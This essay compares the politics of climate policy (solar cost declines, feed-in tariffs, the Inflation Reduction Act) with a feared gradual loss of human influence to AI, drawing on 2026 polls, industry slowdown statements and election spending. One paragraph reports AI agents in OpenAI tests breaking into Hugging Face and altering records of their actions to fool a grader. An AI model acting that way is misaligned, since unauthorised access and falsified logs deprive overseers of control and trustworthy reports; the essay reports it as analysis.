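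Those gains are most likely to matter where voters already favour a measure that the government neglects. Berglund and colleagues cite research on American movements which found that protest rarely changed policy without favourable public opinion and political allies. Protest is therefore unlikely to achieve much where voters resent a fuel tax or the governing party rejects climate policy outright. Researchers have studied climate protest mainly in Germany, Britain and the United States. Together, these countries emit far less than China, whose government would not allow a movement like Extinction Rebellion.

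## Cheaper clean energy and policies that build their own support

China's government would not allow mass climate protest, yet China installed more solar power in 2025 than the rest of the world. Its officials had good reasons to do so even if they never thought about the climate, since solar panels were cheap, Chinese companies made most of them, and solar power reduces the need for imported fuel. Emissions can evidently grow more slowly without anyone caring more about warming. But panels became cheap partly because earlier buyers, some of whom cared deeply about the climate, paid far more than the electricity was worth.

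### Wright's law

In 1936 the American engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about a fifth each time the total number built doubled. Economists have since found similar patterns for many manufactured goods. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed share with each doubling of cumulative output, which means everything produced so far and not just this year's production. If the first unit costs C₁, the cost after Q units is

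C = C₁ × Q^(−b)

Doubling Q multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). If b is 0.32, this factor is about 0.8, so the cost falls by about 20 per cent. *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) gives roughly this rate for solar panels since the 1970s.

| Doublings | Cumulative output compared with the start | Cost left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 80% |
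| 2 | 4 times | 64% |
| 4 | 16 times | 41% |
| 8 | 256 times | 17% |

Capacity doubles quickly when an industry is small. The world had 2,392 gigawatts of solar power at the end of 2025, 511 of them added that year. At that pace the next doubling will take nearly five years and the one after it more than nine, so costs will fall more slowly even if Wright's law continues to hold.

*Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026) puts the average cost of electricity from new solar farms at $44 per megawatt-hour, 89 per cent less than in 2010, and from new onshore wind farms at $33. These figures spread the cost of building, financing and running a plant over all the electricity it will produce. More than 90 per cent of the large renewable projects completed in 2025 produce electricity at a lower cost than the cheapest new fossil-fuel plant in the same market.

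That comparison makes solar look cheaper than it is, because it leaves out the cost of supplying power at night. But batteries have become about 95 per cent cheaper since 2010, and at good sites, electricity from a solar farm with enough batteries to meet demand 95 per cent of the time now costs less than $85 per megawatt-hour. Electricity from new gas plants costs close to $100 in Japan, Germany and Italy, but only $50 to $60 where gas is cheap. Dardour and colleagues work for IRENA, an intergovernmental agency that promotes renewable energy, but they also report that solar electricity got no cheaper in 2025, because higher financing costs cancelled out a fall of about 6 per cent in the cost of building solar farms.

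### What made solar panels cheap

Wright's law describes a correlation between output and cost, and output could rise because cheaper panels sell better. Kavlak and colleagues tried to find out why costs fell by working out how each part of a panel contributed to its cost. In 2015 dollars, a panel cost $29.07 per watt of capacity in 1980, $4.08 in 2001 and $1.08 in 2012.

It is hard to divide the credit for cheaper solar panels, because the saving from each improvement depends on which others came before it. Panels turned 8 per cent of sunlight into electricity in 1980 and 15.2 per cent in 2012. That improvement alone would have saved $13.77 a watt in 1980, but only 97 cents if it had come after all the others, when panels were already cheap. Kavlak and colleagues used a formula that doesn't depend on the order, and credited efficiency with $6.30 a watt, or 23 per cent of the total fall in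 cost. They then sorted such improvements by what had produced them.

| Source of the improvements | Share of the fall in cost, 1980–2012 |
|---|---|
| Public and private research | 59% |
| Larger factories and bulk buying | 22% |
| Practice on the production line | 7% |
| Other, mainly cheaper silicon thanks to the computer-chip industry | 12% |

Research mattered most before 2001, and after that larger factories mattered about as much as research. Companies build large factories and pay for research when they expect to sell a lot of solar panels, so policies that created a market contributed to both. If half the benefit of research came from private companies, such policies account for about 60 per cent of the fall in cost. If private research achieved nothing, which is unlikely, they still account for nearly a third. Both estimates somewhat overstate the effect of policy, since some early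 customers, such as operators of remote telephone relays, bought panels without a subsidy.

### Who paid for the expensive panels

Japan supported solar power more for energy security than for the climate. It started a large solar research programme in 1974 because the oil crisis had shown how much it depended on imported fuel. It began subsidising rooftop panels in 1994 and for some years had the largest solar market in the world.

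Environmental concern mattered more in Germany. A 1990 law made electricity companies buy renewable power at set prices, an arrangement called a feed-in tariff. A Green and a Bavarian conservative promoted the law together, and the conservative wanted to help owners of small hydroelectric plants. The price was high enough for wind but much too low for solar. In 1998 the Greens won 6.7 per cent of the vote but entered government with the Social Democrats. In 2000 the two parties passed a law that paid owners of solar panels about 51 cents per kilowatt-hour for twenty years, which was several times what households paid for electricity.

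Other customers covered the cost through a surcharge on their bills. In 2004 the Green environment minister, Jürgen Trittin, said the surcharge would cost a household about as much per month as a scoop of ice cream. By 2017 it was 6.88 cents per kilowatt-hour, or roughly €20 a month for a household using 3,500 kilowatt-hours a year. Germans paid a great deal for solar power, which was poorly suited to their weather, and much of the benefit went to people in sunnier countries who bought panels later.

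Chinese companies built solar panel factories largely to supply Germany and other European countries, with help from local governments and state banks. When European subsidies shrank after 2010, China's government created a market at home with its own feed-in tariff. It wanted to rescue an export industry and reduce air pollution as well as emissions. Solar panel prices fell by another two-thirds between 2022 and 2024, which Dardour and colleagues attribute mainly to the expansion of Chinese factories. Some of that fall may be temporary, because manufacturers were selling panels at close to cost.

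A fairly small number of committed people can reduce emissions in countries where hardly anyone shares their concern. The German Greens didn't have to persuade Indian power companies to worry about the climate, because the subsidies they backed helped make solar power cheaper. But the Greens needed allies with other motives, and research programmes and chip factories would probably have made solar cheaper eventually without them. It is unclear how many years the German subsidies saved.

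### How subsidies create their own defenders

Policy feedback is the effect of a policy on later politics. In Olson's example, ten firms that each stood to lose $100 million a year could block a climate policy. A subsidy can create an equally determined group on the other side. If 100 million households each pay $10 a year, the government can give ten solar firms $100 million each. Those firms can afford lobbyists, and their workers and the farmers who lease them land also have a reason to defend the subsidy. If the firms grow and cut their costs, the next law will be easier to pass.

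In 1997, Germany's economics ministry wanted to reduce the payments for wind power that a 1990 law had established. Wind companies, farmers, churches and the metalworkers' union demonstrated against the cut, and a parliamentary committee narrowly rejected it. Karapin (2020) describes the 1990 law as the start of a reinforcing sequence that the law of 2000 greatly strengthened.

*Winning coalitions for climate policy* (2015), by Jonas Meckling and colleagues, proposes as a general strategy that governments should build up clean-energy industries before they penalise polluters. *How to beat the climate crisis* (2015) recommends policies with concentrated benefits, such as feed-in tariffs, over ones that give many people a little. By 2013, 54 countries, states and provinces had some form of carbon pricing. About two-thirds of them had already adopted a feed-in tariff or a required share of renewable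 power, according to E&E News' *Incentives to use more clean energy work best*.

This is weak evidence that the subsidies caused the carbon prices. Politicians find it easier to give money away than to charge for pollution, so subsidies would usually come first anyway. The count also leaves out places that adopted the first policy but never priced carbon. For example, about thirty American states have set renewable-power targets, but only about a dozen put a price on carbon.

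Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, including Meckling, set a stricter test in *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (2017). Researchers should identify what was blocking a tougher policy, explain how an earlier policy removed the obstacle, and show that the tougher policy then passed. They admit that this is very hard to do. They also warn that governments can get stuck with a bad policy, because wasteful subsidies create defenders too. US law has required fuel companies to use biofuels since 2005, and farm states defend the rule fiercely even though scientists still argue about whether maize ethanol reduces emissions.

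### What 1,500 policies achieved

Researchers usually pick a policy and look for its effect, so well-known policies get most of the attention. In *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions*, Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues (2024) looked for the effects first. They had a list of about 1,500 policies that 41 countries adopted or tightened between 1998 and 2022. They predicted emissions from buildings, electricity, industry and transport using economic growth, population, weather and each country's own trend, and compared each country with similar ones. They then used a computer to search for dates when emissions dropped well below the predicted level.

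They found only 69 such breaks, with an average fall of 19 per cent. In 63 cases a government had adopted or tightened a relevant policy within two years of the break. Together these successes cut emissions by 0.6 to 1.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. One average-sized success in each sector of every country in the study would close about a quarter of the emissions gap that UNEP then expected for 2030.

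About 70 per cent of the matched breaks coincided with two or more policies. In buildings, bans and phase-outs (of oil heating, for instance) coincided with an average fall in emissions of 32 per cent when governments combined them with other measures, and 13 per cent when they did not. Taxes were the main exception, because their effects were about as large or larger when governments used them alone. Britain's electricity emissions had downward breaks in 2015 and 2016. Britain had introduced a minimum carbon price for power stations in 2013, but it had also subsidised renewable power, tightened pollution standards and announced a coal phase-out.

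Matching by date is not very reliable, though. The study covers 164 combinations of country and sector, with about nine policies each over 25 years. If those policies were spread randomly over time, a random date would have roughly an 84 per cent chance of falling within two years of one, compared with the 91 per cent that Stechemesser and colleagues found. (Real policies tend to cluster, so the true chance is probably lower.) The British case is convincing mainly because other studies have also found that the carbon price cut emissions. A government that adopts five policies at once may also be more determined than one that adopts a single policy, and Stechemesser and colleagues acknowledge they can't tell which part of a mix reduced emissions.

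Their method also can't detect the most important effect of Germany's solar subsidies, which was to make panels cheaper. Cheaper panels reduced emissions gradually and in many countries, including those used for comparison, so the reduction wouldn't show up as a sudden break in Germany's emissions.

### The American clean-energy credits

The United States has provided the hardest test of the idea that subsidies build their own political support. According to the Roosevelt Institute (2025), American climate policymakers largely gave up on carbon pricing after the emissions-trading bill failed in 2010, and turned to investment in clean industries. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 offered tax credits to companies that built wind farms, solar farms and battery factories, and to people who bought electric cars. *Who will oppose a repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act* (Mihan and Fankhauser,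 2025) cites an estimate that the incentives could be worth $730 billion over ten years. No Republican voted for the act, but its designers hoped that Republicans would defend it once the money reached their districts.

At first they seemed to be right. More than half of the announced projects were in Republican districts, and in August 2024 eighteen House Republicans asked their leader to spare the credits, according to Brookings' *What will happen to the Inflation Reduction Act under a Republican trifecta*. In January 2025 Mihan and Fankhauser identified 32 House Republicans who might oppose a full repeal, far more than the party could lose and still pass one. A month later an energy analyst told Semafor that most of the credits would probably be safe.

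In July 2025 Congress severely cut back the clean-energy tax credits. Only two House Republicans voted against the final bill, and neither did so mainly because of the credits. Buyers of electric cars lost their credit in September, and households that installed solar panels lost theirs at the end of the year. New wind and solar farms could qualify only if they began construction by July 2026 or were running by the end of 2027.

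Nuclear, geothermal and battery projects kept their credits into the 2030s, with new limits on Chinese involvement. Congress also kept a credit for capturing carbon dioxide, raised it for companies that use the gas to extract more oil, and extended one for biofuels. The surviving credits mostly helped industries that Republicans already liked, such as oil, farming and nuclear power, or plants that can supply electricity at any hour. Donald Trump had campaigned against wind turbines for years. Location doesn't explain which credits survived, because wind and solar had also brought plenty of investment to Republican districts.

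The beneficiaries did win some time. The bill the House passed in May would have required most new wind and solar farms to begin construction within 60 days. Republican senators from states with a lot of wind power, including Chuck Grassley of Iowa, helped extend the deadline to a year.

The credits had so few defenders partly because much of the promised investment had not yet been made. Companies had announced more than $843 billion but spent only $321 billion, according to The Daily Climate's *Republicans push to repeal clean energy tax breaks*. Factories that had not been built had no workers to write to Congress. The German wind industry, by contrast, had been growing for seven years when it faced its first serious threat.

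Another reason is that people who benefited locally did not credit the federal politicians responsible. A team including the political scientist Dustin Tingley found this in research described in DeSmith's *For policymakers, standing behind the curtain comes with risks*. Kleinman Center's *Breaking Down or Charging Up* adds that few workers mobilised to defend the programme. It proposes clearer communication, quicker benefits and help for beneficiaries to organise. These might have helped, but Republicans also wanted to pay for large tax cuts, and cutting the credits saved roughly $500 billion over ten years. German customers paid for their subsidies through electricity bills, so that money could not fund a tax cut.

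Older clean energy industries have done better, even in conservative states. Texas produces more wind power than any other state, and its landowners and rural schools have received money from wind farms for two decades. In 2025 the Texas Senate passed three bills that would have held back wind and solar power, but all three died in the state House. Subsidies can create their own defenders, but this seems to take longer than the three years the federal credits had.

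### Does clean energy replace fossil fuels?

Dardour and colleagues estimate that renewable power avoided 8.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, compared with a world that burned fossil fuels instead. Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels still rose that year. Adding clean power reduces the amount of fossil fuel a country burns for electricity only if it adds more than demand grows, so solar and coal use can both reach records in the same year. If demand grows by 50 units a year and the country adds 40 units of clean power, it burns more fossil fuel than before. If it adds 60, it burns less.

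China led the world in building wind and solar power, yet its carbon dioxide emissions grew by more than a fifth between 2015 and 2024 because demand grew faster than clean supply. In 2025 its electricity demand grew by 5 per cent, or about 500 terawatt-hours. That year it added 315 gigawatts of solar power, enough to produce about 440 terawatt-hours a year at the average output of new solar farms worldwide. The almost 120 gigawatts of wind turbines it also added would more than cover the rest of the increase. Output from China's fossil-fuel power stations fell by about 1 per cent, the first annual fall in a decade.

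China's total emissions barely changed in 2025. Lauri Myllyvirta of the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air estimated a fall of 0.3 per cent, while the Global Carbon Project, an international group of scientists, had projected a rise of 0.4 per cent. The chemical industry burned more coal, which offset much of the fall elsewhere. Some of that fall came from a construction slump that reduced demand for cement and steel, not from cheap solar power. However, about half the new cars sold in China can now run on electricity. They add to demand for power but replace petrol, so the power figures alone understate the effect of clean technology.

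Emissions could still rise again after one flat year if a drought reduces hydropower or demand grows faster for a few years. Coal still supplies about half of China's electricity, and companies have continued to open coal plants. Cheap solar power is a good reason not to build more of them, but it gives owners less reason to close existing ones. An owner has already paid for the plant and will keep running it whenever electricity sells for more than the coal costs, as it often does after sunset. Since 2024 China has also paid coal plants to stay available even when they produce little.

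Britain went further because it made burning coal more expensive as well as making clean power cheaper. Coal supplied about 40 per cent of its electricity in 2012, and its last coal plant closed in September 2024. Gas replaced some of that coal, and Britain's demand for electricity was falling, which made the change much easier than it would be in China. China has so far promised to cut its emissions by 7 to 10 per cent from their peak by 2035, a much smaller cut than the world as a whole would need for a good chance of keeping warming below 2°C.

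## Which explanations apply to AI-driven loss of influence

A company that buys solar panels to save money cuts emissions even if its managers never think about the climate, but if it replaces its staff with artificial intelligence (AI) for the same reason, it may do harm that nobody there intends. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that enough such replacements could leave people unable to steer the economy, the state and culture.

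People can steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues think people have most of their influence because the systems need them. Pay for labour is about 60 per cent of US output and consumer spending is about 70 per cent, so companies depend on people as workers and customers. Governments need people to pay taxes and serve in the army, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Even a harmful ideology needs living believers, which limits the damage it can do.

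AI could weaken all of these connections. If it does most work better and more cheaply, most income no longer goes to workers, who then have less to spend. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to voters, as is already the case in some oil-rich states. AI systems could also produce and spread ideas without needing people to believe them.

Repairing one system can put more strain on another. Suppose AI companies earn most of a country's income, and the government taxes them to pay every adult enough to live on. Nobody goes hungry, but people now depend for money on a government that has little need for their work or taxes. They can't pressure it by threatening to strike, and they pay too little tax for a tax revolt to be a serious threat.

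In this argument, people can lose influence even if every AI system obeys. In the milder version, people stay rich but decide less and less. In the worse version, they can't afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them.

The argument is mostly theoretical. Kulveit and colleagues report that labour's share of US output has been stable for over a century, so that measure showed no loss when they wrote. Governments must also have reasons to look after people besides needing their work. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians hesitate to cut pensions because pensioners vote. Norway stayed democratic after it found oil. But neither example shows what would happen if a government needed almost nobody's work, because pensioners live among workers who expect to retire, and Norway was already a democracy.

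### What the public knows

The AI equivalent of climate awareness would be knowing that people can lose influence as AI replaces their work and judgement, that this can happen even if every system does what its owner asks, and that it is dangerous. People can easily confuse this concern with two more familiar ones.

| Worry | What goes wrong | What would seem to fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | People lose their wages | New jobs, or an income from the government |
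| Rogue systems | AI disobeys its owners | AI that reliably obeys |
| Loss of influence | Companies and governments no longer need people | Keeping people necessary, or other ways to hold the powerful to account |

Americans worry a lot about AI, but most of their worries don't show whether they know the argument about AI-driven loss of human influence. In March, 70 per cent expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up 14 points from a year earlier (Birnbaum, 2026, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them*). In an October poll, 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers and 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*).

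The same poll included the question that came closest to measuring concern about influence. In it, 62 per cent saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, nearly as many as the 65 per cent who saw a high risk to jobs. But the question is about personal dependence, which is different from loss of influence. Someone who can't plan a holiday without a chatbot may still have a vote that counts, and a dock worker who never uses AI could lose all bargaining power to it.

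About eight in ten Americans say it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Respondents may have been thinking of a rogue program, an armed drone or the power of a few company owners. One respondent, a truck driver in Minnesota, mentioned self-driving trucks and the film *Terminator*. He also said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it", which is closer to the argument about loss of influence than either of those examples.

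The public is uneasy, but these polls can't show whether many people know about gradual loss of influence. Pollsters could test this better by describing a country with obedient AI and generous incomes for all, and asking whether its citizens would still be in charge.

It is also unclear how high voters rank AI. Just before the November midterm elections, HR NEWS reported in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) that voters did not yet rank it high among the issues that decided their votes. Yet in exit polling cited in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, 56 per cent called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor". Mentioning data centres probably raised that figure. Birnbaum reports that 65 per cent of Americans oppose having one in their community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise.

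### Competition between companies and between states

The free-riding explanation has more direct evidence for AI than for climate policy, at least among the companies that build the most capable systems. In July 2026, senior employees of several of these companies signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). They asked the US government to support a global effort to slow the automation of AI research.

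That month, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during tests by OpenAI. They then altered records of their actions to fool an automatic grader, according to *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* in The American Conservative. Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, cited the incident on 12 September when he called for slower progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that a commercial race to the bottom could make the risks worse. He proposed independent evaluators inside each company, coordination between companies in democratic countries, and eventually agreements with authoritarian governments. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI expressed support the same day.

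Companies that all want to slow down may not be free riding in the strict sense. Suppose two companies each decide whether to hold back or race. The table gives the value of each outcome to one of them.

| Outcome for the company | If it is a free rider | If it only fears being left behind |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| It races and its rival holds back | 4 | 2 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
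| It holds back and its rival races | 0 | 0 |

A free rider does better by racing whatever its rival does, but a company that only fears being left behind does better by holding back if it is more than 50 per cent sure that its rival will too. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes a model of a two-sided race that includes this second situation, in which both sides would prefer to pause but each fears that the other would exploit a pause. Inspections might be enough to get both sides to pause in that case, whereas free riders also need penalties. Inspecting is difficult, though, because a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

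The companies' statements fit the milder problem, but a free rider would also call for everyone to slow down, so their conduct is better evidence. That evidence is mixed. Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It also plans to wait 14 days before using a newly trained advanced model in research on future ones, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Google released four advanced models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

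The delay did not obviously hurt Anthropic. Its shares rose 16 per cent on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. But a broker had recommended the shares that day, which may explain the rise, and a six-week delay is a small sacrifice compared with stopping.

Governments did little to help the companies cooperate. Two days after the essay, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Donald Trump had told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins. The Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The accusation has some basis, since Amodei wants the United States to block chip exports to China so that American companies can be more careful.

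Competition law was another obstacle. On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI for allegedly agreeing to slow down. Amodei had written that the companies would need an antitrust waiver to coordinate their pace, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had said he would not wait for one (Stan, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026). The law firm Vinson & Elkins considers joint safety tests lawful but thinks an agreement between rivals to hold back innovation comes close to what the law most clearly forbids (Legal 500, *Demandados por querer ir más despacio (Video)*, 2026).

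On 29 September the leading companies signed a voluntary AI accord at the White House. By the end of November Congress had passed no new law on the subject, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). On 3 December officials and the companies set dates for carrying out the accord. Each company must hire an external auditor by the end of the year and adopt minimum internal standards by 31 January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

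Amodei thinks that voluntary promises are too weak, because a single company that abandons them could endanger the public. On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five legal requirements:

- risk assessments that also cover training and use inside the company
- tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders
- evaluators with the same access as employees
- a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help to improve later ones
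- powers to block a model whose abilities outrun its safeguards

OpenAI proposed a limit on how much more intelligent than people AI may become. Companies could raise the limit only after proving their safeguards at each level. OpenAI did not specify what governments should do or what would happen to a company that broke the limit.

These proposals are mainly about losing control of a few very powerful systems. A 90-day wait would not stop a bank from letting AI decide who gets a loan, or a law firm from replacing its junior lawyers with AI. OpenAI's leaders raised a concern closer to that of Kulveit and colleagues when they warned that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if people couldn't understand it.

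Competitive pressure on AI developers is therefore well documented, partly in their own words, but its role in a gradual loss of human influence is still a prediction. A supermarket that keeps its human buyers while rivals use cheaper AI might well lose customers, and a country that keeps human officials might fall behind one that replaces them with AI, but the events of 2026 did not test either claim.

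### Money for and against regulation

AI companies have a lot to lose from regulation. Some of their owners spent heavily to prevent it, but others spent even more to promote it. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* compares the two main funding networks in the midterms.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
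| Prominent backers | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, investor Marc Andreessen | Anthropic, AI safety advocates |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

The success rate of Leading the Future, an AI super PAC, is a poor measure of its influence because many of the candidates it backed had safe seats. Only 5 per cent of direct spending by AI political groups went to contested general-election races, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The network also routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, and a watchdog says this broke disclosure rules.

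Leading the Future's best-known victory came in June, when it spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law and was running for Congress. Bores lost even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him. After OpenAI employees protested, Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million. In November, voters elected to Congress the people who had written Colorado's and California's AI laws. In Florida, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor and publicly supported state AI rules that the group's funders opposed.

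Blocking a law is easier than passing one. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out that regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, and a president who dislikes regulation could also veto it. Because these obstacles could delay regulation even without the spending, it is hard to say how much of the delay the spending caused. The spending figures alone are not enough to make an estimate like Meng and Rode's for the American emissions-trading bill.

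Companies can also want regulation for selfish reasons. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes rules to suit itself. Large companies can afford audits that small ones can't. Karpf (2026) objects in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was leading the race that Amodei, its chief executive, wanted to slow. Amodei says the rules should cover only companies at or near the frontier of AI, but he has not said where the cutoff is.

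But some of what he asks for would be awkward for Anthropic. He wants states to remain free to pass tougher laws and companies to stay liable for harm even when they follow the rules. The blogger thezvi notes this with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Anthropic's lobbying has been less clear on state laws. According to UA.News, after a draft of a bill Anthropic was promoting in Congress became public in October, one of the company's main lobbyists promised to revise it, including the part on whether federal rules override state ones.

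There is direct evidence of organised opposition to AI regulation, although the AI industry is more divided than the oil industry was. Both networks promote AI, as NDTV Profit observes, but they fought over how to supervise the companies that make it. A law that kept people in jobs or decision-making roles that AI could take over would probably face much wider opposition, because every employer that hoped to save money by using AI would have a reason to resist it. That would resemble the politics of fossil fuels, but the comparison can't be tested until somebody proposes such a law.

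### Near losses and distant ones

Discounting matters less the sooner a loss arrives. The table shows what a future harm is worth today, as a share of its full size, at the discount rates Stern and Nordhaus used for climate change.

| Years until the harm | At 1.4% a year | At 5.5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 93% | 77% |
| 15 | 81% | 45% |
| 30 | 66% | 20% |

If people lost their influence within five years, the choice of discount rate would hardly affect how much it was worth paying to prevent the loss. Over 30 years, the lower rate would justify paying more than three times as much as the higher one.

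Nobody knows which period is right. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50 per cent chance that people would gradually hand over control to AI in a way that led to extinction. He thought the handover most likely between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. Discounted to 2026, harm in that last decade would be worth 72 to 82 per cent of its full value at Stern's rate and 28 to 47 per cent at Nordhaus's. If Critch's probability is anywhere near right, even the lowest figure would justify an enormous effort to prevent extinction.

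Economic growth raises the discount rate under the Ramsey rule. If AI made consumption grow by 10 per cent a year, Nordhaus's other inputs would give a discount rate of 21.5 per cent, and a harm 20 years away would count for only 2 per cent as much as the same harm today. That may be reasonable for a loss of money, but doubling a citizen's wealth doesn't halve their need for political influence, and may increase it, because they may need influence to keep the money. In the worse version of Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, most people would be poorer, which would lower the rate.

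Discounting does not seem to explain much of the response so far. In 2026 Trump objected that China might win, and the AI companies said they feared rivals only months behind. Voters and politicians may still favor the benefits of AI now over human influence later, as they favor disaster relief over prevention, but the evidence for this comes from subjects other than AI.

### Reasons to doubt the danger

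Many people would find it convenient to believe that AI won't weaken human influence. AI's users get help with their work, its investors hope to get rich, and its developers would like to think they are doing good. In the October poll, 50 per cent of Americans said AI was good for them personally, while 42 per cent said it was good for society. People who find an AI assistant useful have a reason not to dwell on what happens when everyone relies on one. But they may also be accurately reporting that AI helps them and worries them.

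Thezvi thinks that Amodei has to believe careful work can make AI safe, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of building advanced AI to set a good example. Anthropic's new shareholders, who paid $81.3 billion for their shares in November, have a similar incentive to believe this. Yet many of the people with the most to gain are among the most alarmed. Many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly believe that their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and some want to stop training new ones. If motivated doubt explained their views, we would expect the opposite, although sceptics suspect that company leaders issue warnings partly to advertise how powerful their products are.

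Opinion on AI divides by party, but the size of the gap depends on the question. The first four rows below come from the October poll in The Pulse of NH, and the last comes from the Los Angeles Times.

| Opinion | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI is bad for society | 63% | 47% |
| High risk of people losing the ability to decide without AI | 68% | 55% |
| High risk of greater economic inequality | 66% | 36% |
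| High risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% |
| AI is developing too fast | About 75% | About 50% |

In October, the gap between the parties was widest on inequality, which divided them long before AI, and narrowest on the ability to make decisions. In mid-September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that views did not closely follow party. The pollsters asked different questions, so the October gaps don't prove that opinion is polarising. Opinion could easily polarise, though, since Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax" and climate opinion seems to have followed party leaders.

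A party gap does not prove motivated reasoning either. CBS News found that people who expect AI to take jobs are also gloomier about its other effects, which could be a bias or a sensible inference. A direct test could randomly give some participants shares in an AI company and then ask everyone how dangerous AI is. Researchers ran a similar test on whether taking money from a climate charity made people doubt climate science. Without such a test for AI, the case for motivated reasoning rests on plausible motives and the similarity to climate change.

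### What people think others believe

Pluralistic ignorance has the weakest support of these explanations. None of the 2026 polls described here reports what people think others believe about AI, so they can't show whether Americans underestimate each other's concern.

Research on other subjects gives some reason to suspect that people misjudge each other's views on AI. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), a study of AI agents, reviews older work on people, including a finding that American students overestimated how comfortable their classmates were with heavy drinking. It also reports several cases in which telling people what others really thought quickly changed their behaviour. Experiments that tried this with climate change had much less encouraging results.

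Concern about AI is also easy to see. Two-thirds of voters told exit pollsters that AI would do society more harm than good, and dozens of Democrats won after campaigning against the technology industry. People might still underestimate how many others worry about losing influence to AI, since hardly anyone discusses that worry separately from jobs and rogue systems. An office worker who is uneasy about letting AI make every decision may mistake colleagues' silence for enthusiasm.

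On 12 September, the leaders of AI companies could each read that their rivals also wanted to slow down, but by December they still had no binding agreement to do so. Like the people who promised money to WWF, they had stated an intention, and their rivals still had to guess whether they would act on it.

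## Where the comparison with AI fails

Climate negotiators don't trust each other's promises, but they can check them because emissions are measured in tonnes and warming in degrees. There is no comparable unit for human influence. The comparison with climate change is still useful despite such differences. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviewed academic work that compares AI with nuclear technology and found that writers often use the comparison for purposes that don't depend on similarity. Similarly, a difference between AI and climate change can show which lessons won't carry over, and whether AI-driven loss of influence would be easier or harder to prevent.

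### Measuring influence

Scientists can track warming with thermometers, satellites and ice cores. Chatonsky (2026), in *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, calls this the "legibility" of climate change and says AI lacks it. He is writing about AI that escapes human control. A gradual loss of human influence is even harder to measure, because it can happen without any system malfunctioning.

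Kulveit and colleagues concede that nobody has an outside reference point for how well an economy or a state serves people. They suggest tracking AI's share of national output and of major company decisions, along with the complexity of legislation, which would indicate whether citizens can still follow it. Tax law was hard to follow long before AI, so the last measure would be hard to interpret.

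Existing indices do not come close to measuring human influence. *The Iceberg Index* (2025) uses a simulation of 151 million American workers to estimate how much of the wage value of their skills AI could supply. It measures what AI can do, not whether employers use it or workers lose their jobs, so a judge could score highly on it without having lost any authority.

*Memetic Capture* (2026) proposes an index of human influence over culture with four parts: how much popular work people create, how much of the selecting and recommending they do, how much they interact with each other rather than with AI, and how diverse AI's output is. Each country would choose its own weights, so the same changes could lower the index in one country and raise it in another. Suppose that over ten years the score for creation falls from 80 to 40, the score for interaction rises from 60 to 80, and the other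 two stay at 50. In a country that gives creation 70 per cent of the weight and the other parts 10 per cent each, the index falls from 72 to 46. In a country that gives interaction 70 per cent and the other parts 10 per cent each, it rises from 60 to 70.

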